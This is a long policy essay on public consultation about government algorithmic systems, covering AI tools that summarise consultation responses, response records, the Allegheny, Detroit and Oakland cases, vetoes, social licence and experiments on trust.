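In the DWP test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. It also found no meaningful difference in Consult's accuracy between disabled and non-disabled respondents, which is reassuring for a consultation about disability benefits.

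The claim about reviewers is less certain than it sounds. The two DWP scores come from different phases of the test, and experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases. For answers submitted through a campaign website, i.AI published both comparisons from the same phase. In that phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 when compared with people, slightly below the 0.48 for people compared with each other. It scored about 0.86 in the next phase. A jump that large suggests the score depends heavily on how the evaluators set up the check.

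Reviewers also saw Consult's choices before making their own, and half of their checks took 19 seconds or less. It is easier to accept a plausible theme the tool has chosen than to think of one it missed. The transport tool's scores of 0.75 and 0.93 are consistent with this, although the two tests used different questions. These tools seem good enough to show which common themes matter most. All three evaluations come from organisations that built the tools, so an independent test would be useful.

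### How a serious harm disappears

Suppose 1,000 people respond to a consultation about a benefits tool. For simplicity, each answer has one theme. Three people write that the tool stopped their payments while they were in hospital and that they lost their homes.

| Theme | Answers |
|---|---|
| Payments arrive late | 412 |
| Letters are hard to understand | 287 |
| Nobody answers the phone | 198 |
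| Personal data is not safe | 64 |
| Other | 39 |

The tool counts the three answers among the 412 about late payments. The payments did stop, so this isn't exactly wrong, but an official reading the table would not learn that anyone had become homeless. If the tool created a separate theme for the three answers, that theme would contain 0.3% of answers and come last. i.AI left out themes with fewer than 5% of answers when it checked whether Consult ranked themes correctly in the DWP consultation.

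Accuracy scores would not reveal the problem either. A tool that sorted the other 997 answers perfectly and got these three completely wrong would have an average F1 score of 0.997.

People can also miss rare answers. Transport officials' guidance suggests drawing up themes from a sample of 100 to 200 responses. If only three of 1,000 responses make a point, a random sample of 100 has a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 200 has a 49% chance. Software that processes every response has an advantage here, provided someone sets it to look for more than common themes. The transport tool also looks for rare themes, which its developers call "golden insights".

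### Checking the summary

Officials should be able to open any theme and read every answer behind it. In Scotland, reviewers first saw three example answers per theme and asked for more, so i.AI gave them ten. Ten examples help reviewers check what a theme means, but ten random answers from the 412 about late payments would have only about a 7% chance of including any of the hospital cases.

Someone should also read all the answers that do not fit any theme. Consult used the label "Other" 47 times in the Scottish consultation, while reviewers used it 793 times. About a third of the time that reviewers added "Other", they were replacing "No reason given", so the tool had apparently missed some real reasons. Some of these corrections were mistakes or a way to mark negative answers. Reviewers later felt that the tool's original, longer list of themes had covered most of the missing ones, so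 that list is worth keeping.

Reading the leftover answers would still miss the three hospital cases, because they are in the largest theme. To find them, the agency can ask a model to flag every answer that mentions homelessness, hunger, hospital or danger, whatever its theme, and have a person read all the flagged answers. The agency can test this search by adding a few made-up answers that describe serious harm indirectly and checking whether the model flags them.

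An agency that uses AI to sort consultation responses should have money to read the most serious ones in full, and it could use some of the time it saves to do so. According to National Technology News' *Government reveals AI sped up decision to axe Ofwat*, the AI tool Consult sorted over 50,000 responses about the water industry in around two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If that was 22 hours in total, it comes to less than two seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all.

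Participants can catch errors that officials miss. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, from Reboot Democracy, argues that people should be able to contest how an AI summary represents them. After a small consultation, the facilitator can send everyone the draft and ask whether it includes their point and what is missing. For a large online survey, the agency could give each respondent a reference number to look up the themes assigned to their answer. A woman who finds that her eviction was filed under "Payments arrive late" can then ask for a correction. But someone who has lost her home may never see the draft, so the agency cannot rely on her to find the mistake.

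## Turning what people say into decisions

After an agency has accurately summarised what people said, it still has to decide what to do about it. Local governments often stop before this point, according to *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026). In the experience of Eric Gordon, who has worked with local governments on public engagement for nearly two decades, officials gain politically from holding a meeting but very little from analysing what they collect there. This is one practitioner's view, not a survey, but an agency can guard against the problem with little effort by keeping a *response record*, which lists every concern, the decision made on it and the reason.

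### From a comment to an answer

The facilitator first writes down each concern in the speaker's own words. If a claimant says "Don't use it", the record should contain those words, not "participants sought reassurance about the tool". That paraphrase turns a refusal into a request for reassurance, which a leaflet would seem to answer. When forty people make the same point, one entry with a count and a few quotations is enough, as long as different points get their own entries.

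Each concern then goes to a named person with the power to act on it. A project manager can change a letter but usually can't cancel the project, so a demand to cancel has to go to the chief executive, a minister or an elected council.

The person responsible for responding to a concern accepts, adapts or rejects it by a fixed date. Marking it as "noted" does not count as a decision. If the agency accepts a concern, it states what will change and when. If it adapts one, it states which part it has left out. If it rejects one, it needs to give a reason that addresses the objection, with evidence that participants can check. For example, saying that the tool is accurate does not answer someone who objects to an agency scoring everybody.

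Participants check the draft record before the agency publishes it, and they should decide whether an entry states their concern correctly. They can also dispute the agency's decision. The agency doesn't have to change it, but it should print their reply beside its reasons and ask someone outside the project team to review the disagreement. Evanston, Illinois, used a similar check for health data in 2022. Gordon describes how residents examined figures that put life expectancy in a mostly Black neighbourhood 16 years below the city's average, and added local detail before the city released them.

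Here is part of an invented record for a benefits tool.

| What the person said | Who decides | Decision and reason | What happens next | Participant's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My boss puts two months' wages through at once, so I look rich and then I look broke." | Head of claims | Accepted. The tool would mistake a late wage report for a change in income. | By 1 March, staff will spread late-reported wages over the months worked and test the change on 200 old claims. | Agrees |
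| "Somebody should ring me before my money stops." | Head of operations | Adapted. Staff will ring twice first, except where they suspect that someone has stolen the claimant's identity. | Calls start on launch day. The agency will publish how many payments it stops without one. | Agrees in part: "Two calls are no good if your phone's cut off." |
| "Don't use it. You're treating all of us as suspects to catch a few." | Chief executive | Rejected. The tool would score everyone, and most claimants are honest. But staff now wrongly delay about 900 claims a year, and the agency expects a six-month trial to show that the tool can halve that rate. | The agency will switch the tool off on 30 September unless the rate of wrongful delays has fallen by at least a third. | Still opposed: "You could fix the delays without scoring anybody." |

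The person who wanted no tool at all has lost, at least for now. But the record shows what she asked for, who refused her and what result would prove the agency wrong. In her reply, she also raises an alternative that the chief executive has not addressed and should answer before the trial begins.

### Why objections go missing

Pandey and Saxena argue that public agencies tend to lose this kind of demand. An agency can account only for what it has written down, and it usually chooses the headings, such as attendance, themes and number of comments, before anyone speaks. A question about data security fits under those headings, but a demand to abandon the system or an objection to the idea behind it does not. So officials lose the input that would restrict them most. Pandey and Saxena call this the *legibility trap*, drawing on James Scott's work on how states simplify society to administer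 it. They think it happens even when officials mean well, and that more detailed records under the same headings will not help.

Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents: eight about a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven about police facial recognition in Detroit and seven about surveillance rules in Oakland, California. The documents include contracts, evaluations, policies, ordinances and a few texts from outside government. The researchers read all of them with five categories in mind. The table shows how they applied these categories to a passage from Allegheny's FAQ, where the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings about the project.

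| Category | What the researchers looked for | What they found in the Allegheny passage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether affected people appear in quotation, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all | The county speaks, and no family does |
| Input language | The words officials use for what people contributed | A "priority" and a number of meetings |
| Decision language | How officials justify the decision | Nothing here; elsewhere they appeal to accuracy |
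| Structural position | Whether community views come first or in an appendix | A prominent place, but only for the process |
| Absence markers | What people are known to have said that officials left out | Any account of what people said at the meetings |

Pandey built the list of codes from the first ten documents and applied it to the other twelve. Saxena coded all 22 independently, and the two settled their differences by discussion. They did not publish how often they had agreed.

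### Allegheny County's child welfare tool

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. State law requires an investigation of the most serious reports, and staff choose which others to investigate. Since August 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. The score now reflects the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The model draws on county records of jail bookings, mental health treatment, public benefits and much else, so it has more data on families that rely on public services.

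Pandey and Saxena criticize the county for using "community" to mean service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, while affected families do not appear as participants in any of the documents. They also argue that the official discussion concerned data ownership and accuracy, so nobody had to answer the objection that poverty is not a sign of maltreatment.

According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county collected feedback from important stakeholders and funders at three early meetings. It then held three open meetings and invited over 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. The county says that feedback influenced the project throughout. Pandey and Saxena quote from this passage but stop just before the open meetings.

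They also seem to have misread a list in the evaluation they cite, which is one of eight reports in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The providers, foundations and judge on the list are people the evaluators interviewed afterwards. The evaluators say the meetings were for, among others, "consumer groups", which in American social services usually means people who use the services, or organisations that represent them. The meetings also covered the fear that the tool would preserve or worsen racial and economic disparities. The county left race out of the model, but mainly because including it barely improved accuracy, so the meetings may not have influenced that decision.

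Some families may therefore have attended the meetings. But other parts of the same packet support Pandey and Saxena better than the passage they chose. The evaluators describe the meetings under a heading about "informing" stakeholders, and one person they interviewed said the presentation had stayed the same for two years. When two ethicists reviewed the tool, the county answered their criticism in a published reply that covered consent, errors, racial disparity, training and monitoring, and explained what it would do. The packet has no such reply to anyone who attended the meetings.

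The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the ethicists' review as independent, but the developers' report lists both ethicists as members of the consortium that won the contract. Their review covered stigma and whether families would get effective help, as well as accuracy. The county replied on consent that it already held the data and had the right to use it. A parent cannot learn from that reply whether anyone considered her objection.

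Meeting minutes might settle what people said. Lipton (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*) filed a public records request for the minutes of all six meetings, and the county sent her a large set of files. Pandey and Saxena's 22 documents include no minutes from Allegheny.

The county's later records are more detailed in some ways. For another project, the county held feedback sessions with families who had used its prevention services, especially fathers. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) reports that "all input was incorporated" into development. That can't be literally true if any two people disagreed, and a reader can't tell what any father asked for or what changed as a result.

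Affected people have since made the objections that Pandey and Saxena found missing. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Logan Stapleton and colleagues held seven workshops on predictive models with 35 people who had personal experience of child protective services or worked in them. In a review of research on its tool, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that participants thought such models widened surveillance and perpetuated racism, that the money would do more good if it went to families, and that affected families should have more say. The county concluded that these concerns "did not appear justified" and pointed out that participants had not seen evidence of such models narrowing racial gaps. That is a fair reply to the objection about racism, but it doesn't address the calls to give families the money or more say,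 and none of the tasks the county set itself at the end of the review would give families a bigger role.

Allegheny's newest tool repeats the pattern. Since July 2026 a psychiatrist-led team has offered treatment to 20 to 30 homeless people with severe psychiatric symptoms, and a model suggests 100 candidates a month. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026) lists the date and purpose of every engagement meeting in an appendix. Outreach workers checked lists of possible referrals, and the county used their comments to refine the model. Members of the public spoke at two sessions on how to spend money from opioid lawsuits, and some asked for the harm-reduction approach that the team adopted. But the appendix lists no meeting specifically for homeless people. Many of the intended patients might be too ill to take part,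 but the county could have asked people who used to be in their position. It had particular reason to do so because the team approaches people before they have agreed to join.

### Detroit's facial recognition contract

Detroit police began using facial recognition in 2017, with software from DataWorks Plus. Pandey and Saxena write that the police signed the contract without council approval, but the local outlets Deadline Detroit and WWJ (*Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software*) report that the council approved the $1 million purchase. The contract came up for renewal in June 2020, amid public outcry over the misidentification of Robert Williams and Michael Oliver. The city delayed the renewal proposal for three months.

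The council voted on 29 September 2020. WWJ counted 32 public speakers, an overwhelming majority of them opposed. The council approved the renewal six to three, at a cost of $219,984 for two years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Detroit City Council greenlights $200,000 facial recognition contract*. Campaigner Tawana Petty, one of the speakers, had said that the city was turning a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilman James Tate, who voted yes, said crime victims had told him they wanted "any and all tools". Pandey and Saxena argue that the council thereby treated a claim about racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another.

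That describes Tate's answer reasonably well, but not the whole council's. Metro Times reports that Raquel Castañeda-López refused to support a technology she called "fundamentally flawed and racially biased". Petty's argument did reach the council, and the council voted against it, so better records would not have changed the result.

The council's choice was also narrower than it looked. Residents who wanted a ban were speaking at a vote on a maintenance contract. Biometric Update quotes an official view that the city already owned the software and the licence to run it, so rejecting the contract might not have stopped the police from using the software.

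The campaign did lead to an ordinance, passed by the council in 2021, that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city uses new surveillance technology. It makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police can define these emergencies and the council can approve the use in closed session. Petty predicted that the police would extend such emergencies repeatedly. Pandey and Saxena also argue that collecting testimony for years without answering it is itself harmful, because people lose the sense that speaking can achieve anything. Their main evidence is Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted". One campaigner's exhaustion cannot establish a general harm, but it is a good reason to answer people, even when the answer is no.

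### Oakland's privacy commission

Oakland set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents had organised against a surveillance centre planned with the city's port. Under a later ordinance, the police and other departments need the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The council cannot vote until it has considered the commission's recommendation. To give approval, it must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights will be protected.

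Pandey and Saxena contrast Oakland, where engagement is a legal condition of going ahead, with Allegheny, where the county chose to engage the community and then described doing so. They identify four features that gave Oakland's commission more force: a power to say no that existed before any particular proposal, a review body outside the department under review, a burden of proof that falls on the department, and annual reports on how the department uses the technology. Residents won all four through political campaigning.

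The commission still had trouble getting information. In a 2021 lawsuit, the local group Secure Justice alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to follow up with departments. A commission can do little to review a purchase if the department making it controls the documents. An ordinance could address this by barring a council vote until the commission confirms that it has received everything it asked for, and by funding at least one staff member.

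### How far the argument holds

Pandey and Saxena chose to read documents because their claim is about what officials write down, and interviews would mostly have shown what officials believe they did. But documents cannot show what people said in an unrecorded meeting or what an official quietly changed afterwards. For the Detroit vote, they do not have the council's own record and rely on a WDET news story, *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition*. Any short news report leaves out most of a debate, so the absence of a point from the story is not evidence that the council ignored it.

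The researchers also made it a rule to include one document from the community for each case, to show what officials had omitted, but their list for Allegheny has none. They take the objection about poverty from a separate 2019 study of affected people's views, and two of its authors had led the tool's development. So the developers had apparently heard the objection by then, even if the county never answered it.

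Three American cases with well-organised opponents can show that something happens but not how often. The researchers accept that they have not tested their idea in places where civil society is weaker. They also start from the firm position that participation ought to shift power, and their theory is hard to disprove, because they count an agency ignoring people as evidence of the trap, but when Oakland's law gave people some control, they concluded that the trap had partly moved elsewhere. They do say they would be proved wrong by a public AI system over which good co-design gave a community real control without any outside legal authority. San José comes fairly close, since it dropped two uses of its road-safety software after residents objected. But the city could presumably bring them back, and residents would have no way to stop it.

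Allegheny County's 2024 review contains several of the most constraining objections, so Pandey and Saxena's strongest claim, that such objections are missing from every official record, is wrong. But the county did not produce a decision on each objection, with a reason, from someone who could have acted on it. A response record would expose that failure but would not force the county to decide differently, which is why Pandey and Saxena want both public records of demands not to deploy and independent bodies with legal powers.

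### Ways to give input force

| Arrangement | What the organisation must do | If it disagrees with people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | Hear the advice | It can carry on | It may ask too late or ignore the answer |
| Duty to give reasons | Answer objections in writing | It can carry on once it has explained why | Stock answers |
| Consultation as a precondition | Obtain an outside body's view before an elected council votes | The council can still approve | Withheld documents and emergency exceptions |
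| Veto | Obtain agreement | It has to stop or negotiate | A few people may block what others need |
| Decision subject representatives | Work with trained affected people on purchases and standards | It depends on the powers they receive | They may be few, and may come to think like insiders |

An advisory body is the easiest option to set up and the easiest to overrule. Amsterdam, for example, kept its welfare model going for twenty months against advice. A duty to give reasons takes little more effort. It helps most where someone can test the reasons, as English courts do when they apply the Gunning principles for fair consultation. Without a court or regulator behind it, the duty works only if officials are embarrassed to dismiss an objection, and they may not be if they consider the objection unjustified.

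When consultation is a precondition, the department has to persuade people before it buys, while it still wants something from them. Elected politicians keep the final decision, so voters can hold someone responsible for it. Twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed laws like Oakland's by 2021. This seems the best general arrangement for a public body, provided that the reviewers have staff and access to documents, and that someone other than the department defines an emergency. Emergency approvals should also expire after a few weeks unless the council renews them in public.

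*A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), by Anna Lenhart for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes borrowing a model from medicine. During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) take their experience into account. The FDA now recruits and trains patients to take part in its oversight of drug companies, where they help decide how to design trials, which results to measure, how to weigh risks against benefits and what labels should say. Lenhart wants the government to try the same with *decision subjects*, the people an AI system helps make decisions about, such as whether they get housing, a job or bail. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, would include them in its purchasing, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would include them in writing standards. Congress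 could also add such a programme to future AI laws.

Representatives could help choose how officials measure fairness. With training, they could also question a supplier's figures, which few people can do at a single public meeting.

The comparison with drugs has limits. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, so patients who advise it are advising a body with power over the company. A representative on a purchasing team advises the buyer, which may badly want the system. Most patients also want a treatment to exist, whereas a claimant may not want to be scored at all. If representatives can only help choose between products, that objection will have no more influence than it would in an advisory meeting. The scheme would be stronger if representatives could propose buying nothing and the agency had to publish its response. Lenhart herself warns of participation washing.

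### The case against a veto

Giving participants a veto could stop agencies from listening and then carrying on regardless, but the first problem is that participants lack the authority to decide for others. Nobody elected the 24 people who came to a consultation, and other claimants can't replace them if they choose badly, as voters can with a city council. The 35 participants in Stapleton's workshops had relevant experience but no mandate from other families. Holding elections among claimants would help, though turnout might be low and the keenest campaigners would probably win.

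The other difficulty is that people who aren't consulted may lose out. Child welfare is a hard case because parents can attend a meeting and speak against a screening tool, but a young child whom nobody has yet identified as being in danger cannot. A veto also keeps the agency's previous practice in place. In Allegheny, staff without the tool had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk reports, only 1% of which led to a child's removal within two years. They had also dismissed a quarter of the reports that the model rated most dangerous.

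The county's 2024 review suggests that a veto might have left wider racial gaps in child welfare investigations and removals. One before-and-after study estimated that, among the highest-risk reports, the tool cut the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. It also estimated that the gap in removals among investigated families fell by 73%. Two of the study's three authors had helped build the tool, but a separate evaluation commissioned by the county also found narrower gaps. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, the investigation gap fell by half.

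These figures do not show that the tool was fair on its own. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis in which following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children, which staff reduced to 9% by using their own judgement. The two findings are compatible because the first compares staff before and after they had the tool, and the second compares the tool alone with staff using it. How a gap closes also matters. An earlier evaluation found that disparities in opened cases fell partly because the county opened more cases on white children. Someone worried about missed abuse would call that progress, but a parent who sees the agency as a threat might not.

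Nobody had these results in 2016, when a veto would have counted. Families would have had to weigh the agency's promise against their own experience with the agency, and refusing would have been reasonable. An agency can respond to a refusal by offering a short trial with published results, but it has to ask again before continuing past the trial.

The argument against a veto is also weaker where the people who refuse would bear nearly all the consequences. If an Indigenous community declines to let a company record its speech, outsiders lose a product they had no right to. A benefits tool is an intermediate case, because claimants suffer most of its errors, but other claimants may get their money faster and taxpayers may save money. Claimants' representatives could be allowed to delay such a tool for, say, six months, and the elected council could override them only by a public vote that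 records their objections and its own reasons.

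## Whether consultation earns trust and social licence

An agency that consults people and then overrules them often hopes they will accept the decision because it asked them first. Companies wanted this kind of acceptance, known as *social licence*, long before anyone applied the term to AI.

### From mining to medical records and AI

Many papers credit the mining executive Jim Cooney with coining "social licence to operate" in March 1997. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found earlier uses, including one by the head of an Australian bank in August 1996 and another in a doctoral thesis about colleges. Both writers seem to have expected readers to know the phrase, so it probably came from general business talk about what companies owe society.

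The mining industry made the phrase "social licence" popular. In December 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, said that any company needed a social licence, or broad community consent. He was explaining BHP's failure at Ok Tedi in Papua New Guinea, where sediment had built up along a river. Ellis said BHP knew about the people who suffered most from it, and "we talked to them, but we hadn't listened to them carefully enough". Those people took BHP to court, and the company settled.

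Researchers later applied the idea of social licence to data and AI. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) used it to explain why the public rejected an English plan to share medical records. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) cites a 2018 argument that AI systems need broader social trust as well as legal compliance.

### How fair treatment leads to acceptance

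Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, followed people in an Australian mining region over time to test what affects their acceptance of a mine. They measured the mine's harm to local services and facilities, the quality of people's contact with company staff, and how fairly people thought the company treated them. All three affected people's acceptance of the mine by affecting their trust in the company.

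The researchers used path analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. Suppose, using invented numbers, one extra point on a fairness scale goes with 0.5 points more trust, and one extra point of trust goes with 0.6 points more acceptance. The effect of fairness on acceptance through trust is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points. If either link is zero, fairness has no effect through trust, so an agency cannot assume that a fair meeting will produce acceptance.

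The model also includes the harm a company causes. A company with courteous staff can still lose its social licence if its workers fill every appointment at the local clinic. Because the data come from people's own judgements, some of the influence may also run from trust to perceived fairness, since people who already trust a company may remember its meetings as fairer.

### What does not carry over to AI

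People who live near a mine can see the dust and talk to one another about it. They can also cause costly delays, which gives the company a commercial reason to care what they think. People scored by a benefits model may live anywhere in the country and never meet. Many do not know that the model exists, so their silence does not show that they accept it. Even those who find out can hardly withdraw their cooperation, because they would have to go without their benefits.

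It is also less clear whose acceptance matters. Taxpayers may approve of a fraud model that will never score them. Researchers asked people on benefits and people not on benefits about AI in welfare decisions, and asked each group to guess the other's views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that both groups guessed wrong, especially those not on benefits, and that paying British participants for accurate guesses did not fix this. A national poll showing support for a welfare model is therefore a poor guide to what claimants think.

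If an agency consults 24 of its 100,000 claimants, even a large rise in their trust barely changes average trust among all claimants. The agency can gain social licence only if the other 99,976 hear about the consultation and believe that it made a difference.

### England's care.data programme

A scheme can be lawful and still fail to win a social licence, as happened with care.data in England. The health service planned to collect patients' records from family doctors every month for purposes including planning services and medical research. Care.data was not an AI system, but it used data about people who mostly had not asked to take part.

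The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave a new public body the power to collect patients' records from doctors' practices, which had to hand them over unless a patient opted out. NHS England, which ran the programme, sent leaflets to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*. Within weeks, patients and doctors had objected so strongly that NHS England suspended the programme in February 2014, at first for six months. It closed the programme in 2016.

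The leaflet was a poor way to tell people about such a change. It was not addressed to anyone by name and could easily pass for junk mail. It explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, although the body collecting the records had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients. There was no opt-out form, so patients who wanted to opt out had to ask their doctors, who received no extra time or money to handle these requests.

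Carter and colleagues do not think that a longer leaflet would have saved care.data. People who join medical studies seldom read the consent form closely. They rely on signs that the research is safe and worthwhile, such as who is asking and whether they can refuse. Care.data gave patients few such signs. It also changed the role of family doctors, whom patients trusted to keep their information confidential. Economic growth was one of the scheme's six stated aims, and people were left unsure whether the public would benefit.

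The Academy of Medical Sciences had given some reason to expect support in 2006, when it argued that the public was more willing to allow research on medical records than regulators assumed. But much of the evidence on patients' support for research came from studies that had asked them for permission for a particular purpose. Someone who agrees to share her records for a study of her own illness has not agreed to monthly collection for uses not yet specified. Similarly, a claimant's acceptance of an algorithm that sorts letters does not imply acceptance of one that looks for fraud.

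Carter and colleagues offer an interpretation rather than a measurement, so they cannot show that early consultation would have saved care.data. Patients also had advantages that benefit claimants lack, since they could opt out and their doctors objected alongside them.

### Four steps, and where they fail

The argument that consultation earns acceptance depends on a chain of events. For a claimant, it might go like this:

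1. **She feels heard.** She tells the agency that late wage reports make her income look wrong, and it understands her. This fails if she never learns about the consultation, or if a summary loses her point.
2. **She sees a result.** The agency changes the tool or gives her a reason for refusing. This fails if she hears nothing more.
3. **She judges the agency fair.** She takes this experience as a sign of how it treats people generally. This fails if ten years of unexplained letters have taught her otherwise.
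4. **She accepts its decisions, including those that go against her.** Political scientists call this *losers' consent*. It fails if she thinks the decision is intolerable, however politely the agency reached it.

Under a third of people expect their government to act on the views it hears in a public consultation, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, and that share has fallen since 2021. The figure is an average across countries and covers all kinds of policy, but an agency consulting on AI will face the same doubt.

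Governments have given people reason to distrust consultation. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI risks and policy. None of the three made a particular effort to hear from a diverse public, and policymakers did not respond properly to people's concerns. The study concludes that this is unlikely to build trust, which is plausible, though it compared procedures and did not measure trust before and after. In Detroit, the council heard many speakers oppose facial recognition and then renewed the contract for it, which is unlikely to have increased the speakers' trust.

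The third step is difficult because a consultation is a small part of what people know about an agency. The Max Planck Society reports that acceptance of AI in welfare is closely linked to trust in government. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, mentions a similar link in Taiwan. These are correlations, but they suggest that people are least likely to believe an agency with a bad reputation, even though it has the most to gain from consultation.

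### The effect on people who take part

An American experiment tested the effect of being heard separately from the effect of seeing how a decision came about. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, recruited 181 people online to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before voting, about half talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display that placed interviewees along a line from opposition to support, and could click on a person to read and hear about their experiences. At the end, the researchers told every participant that the vote had gone against them.

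The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Each column shows the effect of one treatment on people who did not get the other.

| Outcome | Being interviewed | Seeing the display |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 (uncertain) |
| Trust in the decision | No clear effect | 0.71 |
| Understanding how the decision came about | No clear effect | 0.77 |
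| Willingness to abide by it | No clear effect | 0.34 (uncertain) |

An effect of 0.71 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, it means that the average person who saw the display trusted the decision more than about three-quarters of those who saw neither the display nor the interviewer. The interview made people feel heard but did not clearly increase their trust. One interviewee, who had not seen the display, explained that "they must have listened" if a vote went the interviewee's way, but not if it failed.

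The display had a smaller effect on people who had also given an interview, raising their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 minus an interaction of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more in the process and were more resentful when they lost. If so, when an agency asks people for detailed accounts of their lives and then overrules them, explaining the decision may help less than it would with people who were never interviewed.

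Each group had 42 to 48 people, and a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the study may have missed a modest effect of the interview on trust. The participants also had nothing at stake in the policies they voted on. Someone whose rent depends on a decision may find it much harder to accept.

### The effect on people who only hear about it

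Most people an AI system affects will never attend a consultation about it. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* describes two German experiments from 2022 that tested whether such people care that others were consulted. Over 3,000 people chose between versions of an algorithm, or chose to have none. The algorithm predicted burglaries in the first experiment and skin cancer in the second. Depending on the version, the developers had not involved stakeholders, had asked for their opinions, or had asked for their consent.

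Involvement made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but accuracy mattered much more. People preferred an algorithm that predicted only 10% of burglaries to no algorithm, even if nobody had been involved and outsiders could not examine it. Letting the police see how the algorithm worked was worth about as much to respondents as predicting another 4.5% of burglaries. In the second experiment, involvement mattered less than transparency.

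The first experiment also found no sign that people valued consent more than being asked for an opinion. So an agency that wants only the general public's approval has little reason to offer affected people more than a chance to give their opinion. But most respondents could expect protection from burglary without expecting the police to watch their own street more closely. People who live on the streets the algorithm picks might care much more about having a right to refuse.

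More recent studies have tested safeguards for individual cases. In an experiment in *What Do People Want From Algorithms* (2025), people found government algorithms more acceptable if they came with notice, an explanation, a hearing and human involvement. In the welfare research, telling people that they could appeal to a human official increased trust only slightly. Claimants may care more about being able to challenge a decision about them than about a meeting that other claimants attended, but neither study compared the two.

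Nobody seems to have run the experiment that a benefits agency most needs. The agency would randomly assign claimants to three groups, invite the first to a consultation, tell the second what the consultation had changed, and tell the third nothing. A year later, it would ask all three groups what they think of it. The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. An agency will not learn much about its social licence by asking 24 participants whether they trust it more after three sessions, because their answers will mainly reflect whether they enjoyed the sessions.

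### Being trusted and deserving trust

In the American experiment, the researchers fixed the decisions in advance so that every participant would lose. They chose which interviewees each person would see, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that opposed it and opponents saw one that supported it. This was a sensible way to study how people take defeat, but it also means that a convincing display of other people's views raised trust in a result that those views had not produced. One participant who had not seen the display correctly suspected that the process was "rigged".

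People's trust depends on what they believe, but whether that trust is deserved depends on how well the system works, whom it harms and what the organisation does about its mistakes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as recognition, meaning the audience's judgement that someone is using power rightfully. On that definition alone, the fixed vote was reasonably legitimate. The article avoids this conclusion by also requiring that people have a real chance to contest decisions before reviewers who can change them.

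People can also trust a system too much because they helped make it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, July 2026) reported on 12 people in the UK who each helped build an AI agent to represent their preferences about home energy use. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview, the participant corrected the description, compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own, and had it revised where the answers clearly differed. Later, the person and the agent separately answered questions about new scenarios.

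Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, one agreed somewhat and one strongly disagreed. But their separate answers matched their agents' much less well than these ratings suggested. Some agents matched their owners on every scenario, while others nearly always took the opposite side. People sometimes chose "neither", but agents never did. The agents also resembled one another more than the people did. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on charging electric cars more slowly during shortages of renewable power, the agent was for it and the person was against.

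Participants could not see this pattern because each saw only one agent. They had also tested it on just a few scenarios and watched most of its mistakes disappear. Fell calls the result an "overtrust engine" and suggests other causes: people like things they have helped to build, they accept vague descriptions as personal, and they may prefer an answer that makes them look kinder. Some participants decided the agent's answer was better than their own.

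Twelve people are too few to show how common this is. There was no comparison group of people who received an agent without helping to design it, so participants might have trusted the agents just as much without that involvement. Fell also points out that people's views on unfamiliar subjects change from week to week, so a later answer is an imperfect test of an earlier one. But the agents' shared leanings are harder to explain that way.

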